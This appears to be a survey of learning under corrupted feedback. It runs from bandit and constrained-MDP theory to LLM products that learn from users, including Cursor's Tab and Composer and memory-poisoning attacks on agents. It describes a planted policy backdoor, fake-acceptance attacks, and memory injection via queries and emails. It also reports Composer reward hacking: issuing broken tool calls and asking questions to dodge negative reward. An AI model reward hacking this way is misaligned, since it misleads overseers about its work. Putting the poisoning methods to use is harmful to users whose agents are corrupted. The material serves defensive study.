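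| Total corruption | Lykouris and colleagues, adversary commits first | Chen and colleagues, adversary commits first | Chen and colleagues, adversary sees the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 11,110 | 1,010 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 111,100 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,002,000 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 |

No learner can lose more than a million here, so the two largest entries provide no useful guarantee. False transitions do more damage than false rewards. With 100 units of each, the bound for an adversary that commits first rises from 1,100 to about 21,200.

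Chen and colleagues' algorithm is slow because it has to consider every policy, and a task with just ten states, two actions and ten steps has 2¹⁰⁰ policies. In a later version of their paper, Lykouris and colleagues call the algorithm computationally inefficient and say it does not seem to extend to linear MDPs, which the Lykouris method covers.

### Why the attacks and the defences are both right

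An attacker can steer UCB1 with 354 units of corruption, while other learners have guarantees against corruption. These results are compatible because a defended learner keeps testing options that look bad, and each test requires more corruption from the attacker.

Suppose the designer of the route-choosing robot knows that total corruption will not exceed 354. An average of *n* scores can then be wrong by at most 354/n, so the designer adds that amount to each option's uncertainty bonus. The robot now has to take the inner route about 1,000 times before it can dismiss it, and at 0.8 per trip the attacker would need more than 800 units to corrupt all those scores. The attacker reaches its limit after about 442 trips, after which the inner route scores its true 0.9 and the robot returns to it. A higher limit on corruption leads to more tests, so an attacker within the limit always runs out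 before the robot dismisses the route. But the robot makes these tests even when nobody attacks it, and each trip on the worse route loses 0.3.

A learner that does not know the corruption limit *C* in advance cannot add the right amount to allow for it. If its regret grows like √T without corruption, Ma and Zhou's attack can steer it using total corruption that also grows like √T, and its true loss is then proportional to *T*. Chen and colleagues' bound for an adversary that sees the learner's choice is √T + C², which also reaches the order of *T* when *C* is about √T. The C² term therefore seems unavoidable for learners of this kind.

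The linear bound is possible when the adversary has to commit before it sees the learner's choice. An attacker that doesn't know which route the robot will take must lower the inner route's score on every trip in case the robot chooses it, and over a million trips these reductions add up to 800,000. The learner must also randomise, because an attacker can predict the next choice of a deterministic rule such as UCB1. In the online services that Jun and colleagues describe, the attacker sees the action before it changes the reward, so the weaker guarantee applies.

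### When the forged signal is the safety cost

A learner can have low regret under corruption and still commit many safety violations. If the attacker forges the cost that defines the constraint, the learner may become unsafe even when its reward record is accurate.

In the last section's example, the robot was allowed to spend an average of at most one step per trip beyond its warning line. The careful route averaged 0.2 such steps and the ledge route 4.2. An attacker could subtract 3.5 from the recorded cost of each ledge trip, which would lower the route's average to 0.7 and make it appear to satisfy the limit. The robot would then always take this faster route, so the attacker would have to forge the cost of every trip.

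Adding false cost to the careful route takes much less tampering. If the attacker raises its recorded cost to 5.2, both routes appear to break the limit, and the ledge route appears to break it by less. A learner that falls back on the smallest estimated violation will take the ledge route and rarely test the careful one, so the attacker rarely has to tamper with the signal. However, this attack is easier to detect. The log shows 4.2 unsafe steps per trip, so anyone who checks it can see that the robot is over its limit, whereas the log shows a safe robot in the attack that takes more tampering.

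With a state-wise constraint, the total budget offers little protection. One forged measurement can be enough for an unsafe action to be certified as safe, and a single fall from the platform may destroy the robot.

Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how far forged costs can distort what a learner believes. Their "cost" is the quantity that the learner minimises and not a separate safety limit. But one of their results concerns the estimated total cost of a fixed policy, and it applies equally to a safety cost. If the discount factor is γ and the attacker changes each step's cost by at most *e*, the estimated total is wrong by at most

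e / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.02, the error is at most 0.2, so a designer with a threshold of 1 could train the robot to a threshold of 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the error could be as large as 2, and no positive threshold would be low enough.

This calculation assumes a separate estimate for every state. A learner with fewer parameters than states can spread an error from one state to others. Huang and Zhu simulated a random walk over 20 states and estimated its future costs with a three-parameter curve. When they changed only the cost at the last state, from 1 to 20, the estimates at other states became badly wrong too. The shared parameters that protected the robot with half loads do harm here, because one false cost changes the estimates at every state.

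Huang and Zhu also derive a "robust region", the minimum amount of forgery an attacker needs to make the learner adopt a given policy. Suppose two routes differ by 1.0 in total discounted cost and γ is 0.9. To reverse their order, the attacker must shift at least one of the totals by 0.5, so it has to change some step's cost by at least 0.05. Any attack below 0.05 fails, but a larger one may also fail.

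A safety constraint usually has no such margin. Its margin is the distance between a policy's cost and the threshold, and the best safe policy tends to incur all the cost the threshold allows. Even a slight reduction in the recorded costs can then make a policy just over the threshold look acceptable. Training to a lower threshold creates a margin but sacrifices some reward.

### A trigger planted during training

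A company may deploy a policy that somebody else trained. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the supplier can plant a backdoor in the policy, so that it behaves safely until a particular pattern appears and then behaves unsafely. The attacker does not need access to the feedback after deployment.

The simulated robots had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, in rooms that also contained five vases. A particular arrangement of the vases was the trigger. In training episodes without the trigger, the policy learned to imitate a safe policy and avoid the actions of an unsafe one trained only for reward. In episodes with the trigger, it learned the reverse. The table gives results for policies trained using RCPO, a safe learning algorithm, with the trigger in one episode in ten. The cost limit was 25. The right-hand columns show that the trigger had little effect on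 an ordinary RCPO policy.

| Robot | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger | Ordinary policy, no trigger | Ordinary policy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 16.3 | 41.9 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Point | 22.6 | 45.9 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
| Ant | 19.7 | 27.8 | 20.4 | 22.0 |

In all three tasks, the backdoored policy also earned more reward when the trigger was present, so a drop in performance would not reveal the backdoor. Guo and colleagues tested 45 combinations of robot, safe learning algorithm and trigger frequency. In 40, the average cost exceeded the limit only when the trigger was present, and the reward did not fall. In the five where the attack failed, the trigger had appeared in only one of every 20 or 25 training episodes. Costs varied widely between episodes, so these averages do not predict the cost of a single episode.

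Guo and colleagues say that existing defences target backdoors that reduce reward, and that none covers backdoors that raise safety cost. They mention that a user might continue training a downloaded policy, but they tested policies without further training. Ordinary exploration after deployment seems unlikely to remove the backdoor, because the robot may never encounter the trigger arrangement and would then have no data to correct its behaviour.

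### Limiting violations as well as regret

Few methods limit both regret and safety violations when feedback is corrupted. A 2025 algorithm by Stradi and co-authors for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) does so if corruption of both rewards and constraints is limited. It runs several copies of a learner, each set for a different amount of corruption, and a master algorithm chooses among them. Its guarantees become too loose to be useful if an adversary controls the rewards throughout.

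*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) removes that weakness for bandits. Rewards may change arbitrarily, and *C* measures only the constraints' total departure from a fixed set of values over all *T* rounds. If the learner sees the reward and constraint value of every option after each round, both regret and cumulative violation grow like √*T* + *C*. The learner does not need to know *C* in advance.

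A robot usually sees only the result of the action it took. In that case, the algorithm first picks options uniformly at random for about T^β rounds, where the designer chooses β. It then restricts itself to strategies that could plausibly satisfy the constraints, given the data so far. More random exploration makes regret less sensitive to corruption but allows more violation. For a million rounds and a corruption of 100, the growth rates without constants are:

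| β | Regret, T^β + C·T^(1−β) | Violation, T^β + C |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 101,000 | 1,100 |
| ¾ | 34,800 | 31,700 |

Stradi and colleagues measure violation against each round's constraint, including the adversary's change. This suits a limit that really moves, such as a repainted warning line, but a forged cost leaves the true limit where it was. The forged and true costs in any round differ by no more than that round's corruption, so if *C* measures the distance from the true costs, switching to the true limit adds at most *C* to the total violation. A more serious problem is the assumption that some strategy satisfies the corrupted constraints in every round, which an adversary could break by making every option look unsafe in a single round.

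The definition of violation also allows some very dangerous exploration, because it uses the average cost of the learner's random choice, not the cost of the option the learner picks. Suppose a robot has four options, and one of them is to drive off the ledge, at a cost that exceeds the limit by 1. The other three each have a cost 0.5 below the limit. The average cost of a uniform choice is 0.125 below the limit, so it counts as no violation. With β = ½, the random phase lasts about 1,000 rounds, and the robot drives off the ledge in about 250 of them.

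## Rewards and safety limits that an adversary changes over time

A forged cost does not change the true safety limit, but some limits do change over time. Suppose a delivery service sends a van across a city every morning. The city changes its tolls and permits overnight, and the service learns the day's conditions only after the van has left. The service has to learn which routes are profitable while the rules for using them change, possibly in whatever way harms the service most.

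### A target that no learner can reach

In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved that a learner facing such an adversary cannot always match the best policy in hindsight while respecting the safety limit. Their example can be restated as a service choosing between two routes. Each trip on a permitted route subtracts one penalty point from the service's total, and each trip on a forbidden route adds one. The average penalty per trip must not stay above zero in the long run.

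| | Open day | Restricted day |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | profit 1, points −1 | profit 1, points +1 |
| Ring road | profit 0, points −1 | profit −1, points −1 |

The city forbids the bridge on restricted days and charges a toll on the ring road. Suppose the first 100 days are restricted. The restrictions might last forever, so a service that wants to keep its average penalty near zero can use the bridge on only about half of these days, and it breaks even. The city then opens the bridge for 100 days, and the service earns 100. If the service had taken the bridge every day, it would have earned 200 and its penalty points would have cancelled out. But it would have had to accumulate 100 penalty points during the restricted days, with no assurance that open days would follow.

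Let *q* be the share of restricted days so far. The "reward-in-hindsight" is the highest average profit that any fixed policy, possibly a randomised one, could have earned on those days while meeting the limit on average. In this example it is

r*(q) = 1 if q ≤ ½, and ½ + 1/(2q) − q if q > ½.

The theorem shows that the opponent has a strategy that defeats every learner. If the learner's average penalty settles at or below zero, its average profit repeatedly falls short of r*(q) by a fixed amount, however long the game lasts.

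The city restricts the bridge until the service has used it on at most three quarters of all days so far, then opens it for the same number of days, and repeats the cycle. If the service's share never falls that low, the restrictions continue and its average penalty ends up at least half a point a day. If the share does fall that low, half of all days have been restricted by the end of the open spell, so r*(q) is 1. By then the service has used the bridge on at most seven eighths of the days, so its average profit is at most 7/8.

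The result therefore rules out one particular comparison policy, the best one that satisfies the constraint on average over the whole run, even though that average lets safe days offset unsafe ones. If safe days could not offset unsafe ones, the target would make even less sense, because always taking the bridge breaks the limit by 100 points in 200 days.

### Easier targets and steadier limits

One response is to set a lower target. Mannor and colleagues show that the service can always secure an average profit of 1 − q in this example, and that no higher continuous target is attainable with a single constraint. When half the days are restricted, this is half of what the service could have earned with hindsight. The service can reach this target with a calibrated forecast, meaning that restrictions occur on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance, and likewise for every other forecast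 probability. Each morning it picks the most profitable mix of routes that would meet the limit if the forecast were right. When the forecast is 80%, it takes the bridge with probability 0.625.

Later work mostly compares the learner with policies that meet the constraint in every round, according to *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025). In the example, the best such policy tosses a fair coin every day and earns 50 in 200 days, half what the cautious service earned. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) defines a target between the two extremes, a policy that stays within its budget over every window of *K* rounds.

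If some policy is safe by a margin, a learner can instead aim for a fraction of the best policy's profit. Suppose the safe policy stays below the limit by at least ρ in every round, and no policy ever exceeds the limit by more than 1. The learner can give the best policy in hindsight a weight of ρ/(1 + ρ) and the safe policy the rest. The safe policy's slack then offsets the best policy's excess, even in the worst round. If profits are never negative, this mix earns at least a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best profit, and some algorithms guarantee roughly that fraction without knowing the best policy. With ρ = 0.25, the fraction is only a fifth. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) also assumes such a margin, and gives bounds that depend on how much conditions vary over the run.

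The margin alone is not enough to avoid the 2009 result. The city still wins even though the ring road is safe by a full point every day and the service knows this.

If the adversary controls only the rewards and the penalties follow a fixed probability distribution, learners can keep both regret and cumulative violation to the order of √T over *T* rounds. Suppose the city sets tolls however it likes but draws each day's permits from a fixed distribution. A route's expected penalty is then the same every day, so a policy that meets the limit on average also meets it, in expectation, on each day. The city can no longer use the tolls to steer the service towards a policy that breaks the limit now and offsets the violation later.

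### Limits that mostly hold still

Real permit rules may change in ways that are neither random nor completely adversarial. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi et al., February 2026) gives bandit algorithms that cover this case as well as the corrupted costs of the previous section. The adversary may change both rewards and constraints, and *C* now measures real changes in the rules. If the city closes the bridge on 5 days out of 200, the bridge's cost moves by 2 each time and *C* is 10. In the 2009 example, where the bridge is closed on half of the days, *C* is 200.

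The target is the policy that the 2009 result ruled out, so the guarantee must weaken as *C* grows. The learner must know the number of rounds, routes and constraints in advance, but it doesn't need to know *C*. Some mix of routes must also satisfy the expected constraints on every day by a margin ρ, though the learner doesn't need to know which mix.

Suppose first that the city publishes the tolls and permit costs of every route each evening. The algorithm then repeats five steps.

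1. Pick a route at random, using the current probabilities.
2. Average all the permit costs published so far for each route, and subtract a margin for random error that shrinks like 1/√t, where *t* is the day.
3. Allow every mix of routes whose reduced average cost is within the limit.
4. Among these, choose a mix that does well on the day's tolls without moving far from the old mix, a technique called online mirror descent.
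5. Blend in a tiny share, 1/T, of a uniformly random choice.

The margin in the second step covers chance but not the adversary, because the learner doesn't know *C*. A few closures early on can therefore push the best mix out of the allowed set. The proof shows that the set still contains a blend of the best mix and the strictly safe one, in which the best mix has a weight of at least

ρ / (ρ + 2C/t).

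With ρ = 0.5 and C = 10, this weight is 0.20 on day 10, 0.71 on day 100 and 0.96 on day 1,000, so the learner is measured against a target that improves over time. The proof divides the run into phases, each twice as long as the last, and uses one fixed blend as the target in each. The random share in the fifth step keeps every route's probability high enough for the learner to return to it when the target changes.

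This argument leads to the √T + C rates for regret and violation in the previous section, but the constants are large. With three routes, one constraint, 95% confidence and C = 0, the violation bound is about 5,800 out of a possible 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds, the bound is about 68,000, or 0.07 per round.

The same rates hold if the service sees only the toll it paid, as long as the city still publishes every route's permit cost. The rates get worse if the service sees only the permit cost of the route it took. The error in a misleading early record of a route then shrinks only as the service uses that route again, which may rarely happen with hostile tolls. The second algorithm therefore starts with the forced trials from the previous section, then runs mirror descent on the allowed mixes. It needs a single route that is strictly safe every day, not just a safe mix.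 With about √T trials of each route, its regret grows like √T + C√T instead of √T + C.

Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some of this extra regret is unavoidable because, when *C* is about √T, any algorithm that holds violation to √T on one problem must have regret that grows faster than √T on another. They could not prove this because the standard tools handle either random or adversarial problems, and the hard cases seem to mix the two.

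### Staying within random limits every day

A van makes a series of choices over a day, one at each junction, so its route is a full decision process. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) let the adversary choose the losses, such as tolls, while the constraint costs are random. They give three algorithms, each with stronger assumptions than the last about what is safe.

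SV-OPS requires only that a policy meeting the limits exists. It chooses among all policies that could plausibly be safe given the data, and this set shrinks towards the truly safe ones. Total violation keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. RHC-UCRL has the same kind of violation bound.

CV-OPS bounds total violation by a constant. It assumes that some policy is safe by a margin, but that policy doesn't have to be given in advance. The algorithm first searches for such a policy and may break the limits during the search, which takes a number of days that does not depend on *T*. It then runs S-OPS with the policy it found.

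S-OPS guarantees, with high probability, that no violation occurs on any day, but it must know a strictly safe policy from the start. Earlier work has shown that without such a policy, no learner can meet this guarantee and also have regret that grows more slowly than *T*, even in a simple bandit, because the learner would have no first action known to be safe.

S-OPS explores by mixing. Each morning it picks a promising candidate policy and calculates *w*, the highest expected cost that the data allow for it. If *w* is above the limit α, the van follows the known safe policy with probability

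λ = (w − α) / (w − β),

where β is an upper bound on the safe policy's expected cost. Suppose a day has ten road segments, the cost is the number of segments in restricted zones, and the limit is an average of 3. The known policy averages 2.5, so its margin is 0.5. For a candidate that might average 6, λ is 3/3.5, or 0.86, and the van tries the candidate about one day in seven. If the known policy averaged 1 instead, the van could try it two days in five. The margin of the known policy therefore sets the pace of exploration.

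### Finding a safer starting point

A service may know a safe policy that barely meets the safety limits, even though a much safer one exists. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, write *d* for the known policy's safety margin and ρ for the largest margin any policy can achieve. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, starts from the known policy and finds one with a margin of at least ρ/2, without breaking the limits while searching.

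The adversary again chooses only the losses. The road network follows fixed but unknown probabilities, and the costs are random. The learner observes only the junctions it passed, the roads it took and what each one cost. It does not need ρ in advance, but it does need the possible states and actions, the limits, the length of the run, and one strictly safe policy with an upper bound on its costs.

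The algorithm begins with a candidate policy that picks roads at random, then works as follows.

1. Each day, follow either the known policy or the candidate, using the mixing rule from S-OPS.
2. After a day with the candidate, update the estimates of costs and of where each road leads. After a day with the known policy, leave everything unchanged.
3. Using the lowest plausible costs, find the policy that appears to have the largest margin. It becomes the new candidate, and its apparent margin is an upper estimate of ρ.
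4. If *d* is at least half the upper estimate, stop searching and keep the known policy.
5. Otherwise, use the highest plausible costs to find a margin that the candidate is sure to have. If this is at least half the upper estimate, adopt the candidate as the new safe policy. If not, recalculate the mixing probability and continue.
6. Once the search ends, run S-OPS from the chosen policy for all the remaining days.

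Suppose *d* is 0.5 and the upper estimate of ρ is 2.4. The known policy's margin is less than half of that estimate, 1.2, so the search continues. If the candidate has a guaranteed margin of 1.3, the service adopts it. The true ρ is at most 2.4, so the new margin is more than half of the true ρ.

With high probability, the regret of MA-OPS grows like √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) and there is no violation on any day. The same paper tightens the regret bound for S-OPS on its own to √T/d. For a million days, *d* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the rates are 100,000 for S-OPS and 11,000 for MA-OPS. These figures leave out large factors for the size of the problem. The bound on the length of the search is proportional to the number of actions and to the squares of the number of steps and the number of states. With 10 steps, 20 states and 3 actions, that multiplies the 1/(dρ) term by 120,000.

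Zuo and Stradi also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm that stays safe every day can improve on how this rate depends on *T*, *d* and ρ. The term 1/(dρ) arises because caution limits information. For example, a service might have two cheap shortcuts, one much safer than the other, without knowing which is which. To be safe in either case, it can take them on only a fraction of about d/ρ of days. Each such trip yields information of order ρ², so the service gains about dρ per day and needs about 1/(dρ) days to tell the shortcuts apart, during which it mostly pays the tolls on its old route.

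### What each promise costs

The table compares the three promises when rewards are adversarial and limits are random, for ρ = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1. The growth rates omit constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the problem's size.

| Promise | Safe policy required | Violation, 10,000 rounds | Violation, 1 million rounds | Regret, 10,000 rounds | Regret, 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
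| Violation grows more slowly than *T* (SV-OPS) | One that meets the limits exists | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Violation has a constant bound (CV-OPS) | One with a margin exists | 16 | 16 | 416 | 4,016 |
| No violation in any round (MA-OPS) | One with a margin is known | 0 | 0 | 220 | 2,020 |

SV-OPS explores most freely and has the lowest regret. Any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √T must have regret of at least order √T/ρ. Such an algorithm has to guard against the possibility that an attractive route exceeds the limit by an amount too small to detect in *T* rounds, and this precaution adds more regret when the margin ρ is small.

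CV-OPS does worse than MA-OPS on both measures here because MA-OPS starts with a known safe policy. The regret bound for CV-OPS predates the tighter analysis of S-OPS, which would probably lower the bound from 4,016 to about 2,000. The constant for CV-OPS can be very large because it grows like 1/ρ⁴. With ρ = 0.1, it is 10,000, which exceeds √T for any run shorter than 100 million rounds.

Here too, "no violation" refers to the expected cost of a randomised choice. In the road example, a candidate whose true average is 6 restricted segments, twice the limit, may run one day in seven, and every day still counts as safe. That may be acceptable for permits, but not near a ledge, where one violation could mean a fall. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives a guarantee better suited to the ledge. The learner's actions satisfy an unknown safety constraint in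 every round, with high probability, and for linear constraints regret grows like √T. However, the paper assumes that the constraint does not change over time.

### One experiment

Almost all of this work is theory, and neither *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* nor the paper by Zuo and Stradi includes an experiment. Mannor and colleagues ran one on a computer's power management. Every 16 milliseconds, a controller decided when to put the processor to sleep. The reward was the share of the interval spent asleep, and the penalty was 1 if an interrupt arrived during that time, because the user might notice the delay. The data were a 90-minute trace with more than 500,000 interrupts, from a benchmark that simulates an average Windows user.

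The test compared two practical methods. The first weighted the penalty against the reward, doubling the weight when the average penalty was above its limit and halving it otherwise. The second used recent interrupts to forecast the next one, then chose the best response within the limit, or the action with the lowest forecast penalty if the average was already too high. For the same average penalty, the forecasting method saved more power. Neither method has the guarantee that comes with calibrated forecasts, which nobody knew how to compute efficiently. The trace was a fixed recording, so nothing in the test could react to the controller the way the city reacts to the delivery service.

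## Language-model systems that learn from their users

Unlike a recorded trace, a chatbot's users can react to the system that learns from them, and some may want it to fail. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Tay appeared on a Wednesday and that Microsoft apologised for its offensive tweets that Friday. By then the company had taken Tay offline because a group of users had worked together to provoke it. Tay would also repeat users' words on request, so it is unclear how much of the abuse it had learned.

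Language-model products now change with use in two main ways. Some companies retrain the model on users' responses. Others leave the model unchanged, but their systems save notes from each task and retrieve them later.

### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its models on users' responses. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company turns the responses into training data.

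The state is the programmer's code, and the action is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. The model assigns each action a probability and samples one accordingly. Exploration means sometimes showing a suggestion that the model would usually withhold, or withholding one it would usually show. A policy-gradient method, the same type that Fisac and colleagues used on their quadrotor, then makes actions with high rewards more likely.

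In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model does best if it shows a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to others elsewhere in the code.

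The method needs data on the current model's own choices, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

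Jain mentions no safety check between training a version and releasing it. Most bad suggestions only distract a programmer for a moment, so exploration usually does little harm, but faulty code that somebody accepts can do more.

### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage because it edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described its training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The training uses real users because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers. Exploration again comes from variation in the model's output, but each trial now takes place in a user's project.

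In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It adjusts the model's weights, then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If there are no significant regressions, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5 with live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell 10.3%. The company also reports two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

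- The training process originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. The company now counts these examples as failures.
- Part of the reward came from the quality of edits, and a clarifying question carried no penalty for bad code. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell. The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

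In the second case, the reward discouraged exploration. A model that asks a question instead of attempting a difficult edit collects no data on whether the edit would have worked. Cursor later found unexpected reward hacking in the simulated tasks it used to train Composer 2.5, so live feedback is not the only cause of reward hacking.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users want to get things done and will object. This defence depends on users wanting the product to work, but a hostile user can accept bad code and complain about good code. Neither of Cursor's two accounts discusses this possibility.

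Tab's simplified reward gives a rough idea of how much false feedback an attack would take. Suppose honest users accept a faulty suggestion 10% of the time, so the model learns to withhold it. Fake accounts then accept it every time. If they account for a share *f* of the times it is shown, the acceptance rate is 0.1(1 − *f*) + *f*. This passes 25%, the rate above which the model learns to show the suggestion, when *f* exceeds one sixth. If honest users see the suggestion 500 times a day, the attacker needs just over 100 false acceptances a day. One sixth of all Tab requests would be about 67 million a day, so the easiest targets are rare situations, such as code that uses an obscure library.

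This estimate assumes that the company does not filter out suspicious accounts. It also treats the situation in isolation, but the model uses the same weights for all code, so honest feedback on other code might correct the error, or the error might spread. Tests before release would probably catch a general decline in quality but could easily miss a fault confined to one library, as ordinary tests missed the backdoors that Guo and colleagues planted.

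### Why one bad record can affect many tasks

An agent with long-term memory keeps a store of text outside the model. After a task, it may save a fact, a summary or a procedure there. When a new request arrives, software typically retrieves the few entries most similar to it and adds them to the model's input. These entries change the agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights.

A hostile message affects the agent only while the message is in the model's input, so the attacker has to deliver it again for every new session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that poisoning the memory takes only one successful write. The agent can then retrieve the false entry in sessions the attacker knows nothing about. Current systems also lack a reliable record of where entries came from, so the agent can later treat a stranger's claim as its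 own knowledge. Suppose an office assistant writes to a client 200 times a year, and a false contact address in its memory misdirects 60% of those messages. One email from the attacker then diverts 120 messages over the year, unless somebody notices.

The defences against corrupted rewards work partly by averaging, which this kind of memory doesn't do. If an agent retrieves the three entries closest to a request, three poisoned entries can fill all three places, even if the store holds thousands of clean ones.

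### Attacks by users and by strangers

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three agents whose users share one memory. The agents looked up health records, shopped online and answered multiple-choice questions. The attacker, an ordinary user with no access to the memory, asked questions that led the agent to generate and store faulty reasoning. In one test, the attacker tried to make the agent retrieve one patient's data when later asked about another.

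On average, 98.2% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of later questions on the targeted subject produced the faulty reasoning. Performance on other questions fell by 10 percentage points in the multiple-choice test but by less than 2 points in the health and shopping tests, where routine quality checks would probably not have revealed the attack.

Honest records can crowd out poisoned ones about the same subject. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a health-records agent whose memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient. Attack success fell from 62% to 6.67% with one language model and from 53% to 0% with another. When the agent retrieved ten entries per question instead of three, success rose to 38% and 27%. The study covered a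 single pair of patients. Dong and colleagues also tested adding honest records, but none concerned the target, and the attack stayed above 80% effective on two of three tasks. The protection may therefore be weakest for a new patient or customer, about whom the memory holds nothing yet.

Outsiders can also poison a private memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent disguised emails and calendar invitations to simulated office assistants. They tested five memory systems with four language models in 16 scenarios. The assistants stored the false content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. The rate was lowest, between 28% and 63%, for a system that treats memories as examples of past work rather than as facts.

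How readily an agent learns makes a large difference. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, that use the same language model. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. The last column shows the product of the two success rates for each class of attack, averaged across classes.

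| Agent | Attacks that reached memory | Stored entries that affected a later session | Attacks that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | 43% |

Hermes also turns completed tasks into reusable procedures and revises them after each use. Dash and colleagues warn that Hermes treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so repeated use can entrench a harmful step. The feedback accurately shows that the step ran, but does not measure whether it was safe.

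### Screening what the agent remembers

Filters designed to catch hostile messages work poorly on memory poisoning, because a false fact does not have to look like an instruction. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters, and the best detected 84% of attacks with visible warning signs but only 42.5% of those without. Retraining two of the filters on poisoning examples and adapting the best one helped only modestly or not at all. Dong and colleagues asked a language model to look for the specific trick used against the health agent, and it flagged 261 of 270 attempts. With the same instruction, the model caught none of the attacks on the other two agents. With a more general instruction, it caught some of those but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions in one of the health tests.

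A screen can also give each candidate memory a trust score. In Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' tests, one language model rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out poisoned entries but left the memory empty. Another model accepted 82 candidates with the highest possible score, and 54 of those were poisoned.

Torres and colleagues had more success with a defence that checks entries twice. Before the agent saves an entry, a language model rates the entry's source, whether the entry contains instructions and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Fixed rules then turn these ratings into a decision. A second check screens entries when the agent retrieves them. The strictest version reduced the average success rate of attacks to below 12% with three of the language models and to 20% with the smallest. It usually lowered the accuracy of the agent's answers only slightly. However, the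 attackers did not know about the defence, so they did not try to evade it.

A 12% success rate is also high if the attacker can keep trying. If 20 emails each had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or 92%. The screen restricts what the agent can learn too, since a client's genuine change of procedure arrives in the same form as a forged one.

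### Limits on what the agent may do

Operators can also limit the actions an agent may take, whatever it has learned, most simply through permissions. An assistant that may write only to approved addresses cannot discover by trial that a new address works better. In Torres and colleagues' tests, politely worded false memories seldom led agents to exceed limits the user had set, such as never sending email without review, but those limits were part of the agent's instructions, which the model can disregard. A limit enforced by separate software works more like the quadrotor's safety controller, but none of the four memory studies tests one. Dong and colleagues argue that permission controls are unlikely to stop their attack because it uses only the access that every user has. Narrower permissions might still help, since an agent allowed to open only one patient's file could not return another's.

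An agent can try almost anything inside an isolated environment, or sandbox, but it cannot learn from real users and live systems there. Cursor moved training out of simulators to learn from them. Operators can also isolate memories by giving each user a separate store. This blocks an attack through shared memory unless the attacker takes over the victim's account, but users no longer benefit from one another's experience. Separate stores do not stop a hostile email, because it arrives in the victim's own inbox.

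Staged release means testing a new version, often on a small group of users, before everyone gets it. It stops updates that do noticeably worse in those tests, but it doesn't prevent bad actions during the trial. Composer's tests before release are an example. Staged release misses changes that come from an agent's memory, because an agent that saves a note changes its behaviour without any new version to test.

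Rollback restores an earlier version of the model or its memory. It doesn't restrict exploration beforehand, but it erases whatever the agent has learned since that version was saved. Torres and colleagues reset each agent to a clean memory between attacks, which was easy because they knew when the poisoning began. An operator who discovers a false entry three months after it was written may have to discard three months of useful notes or search for the bad ones. Rollback also cannot reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or making a payment.

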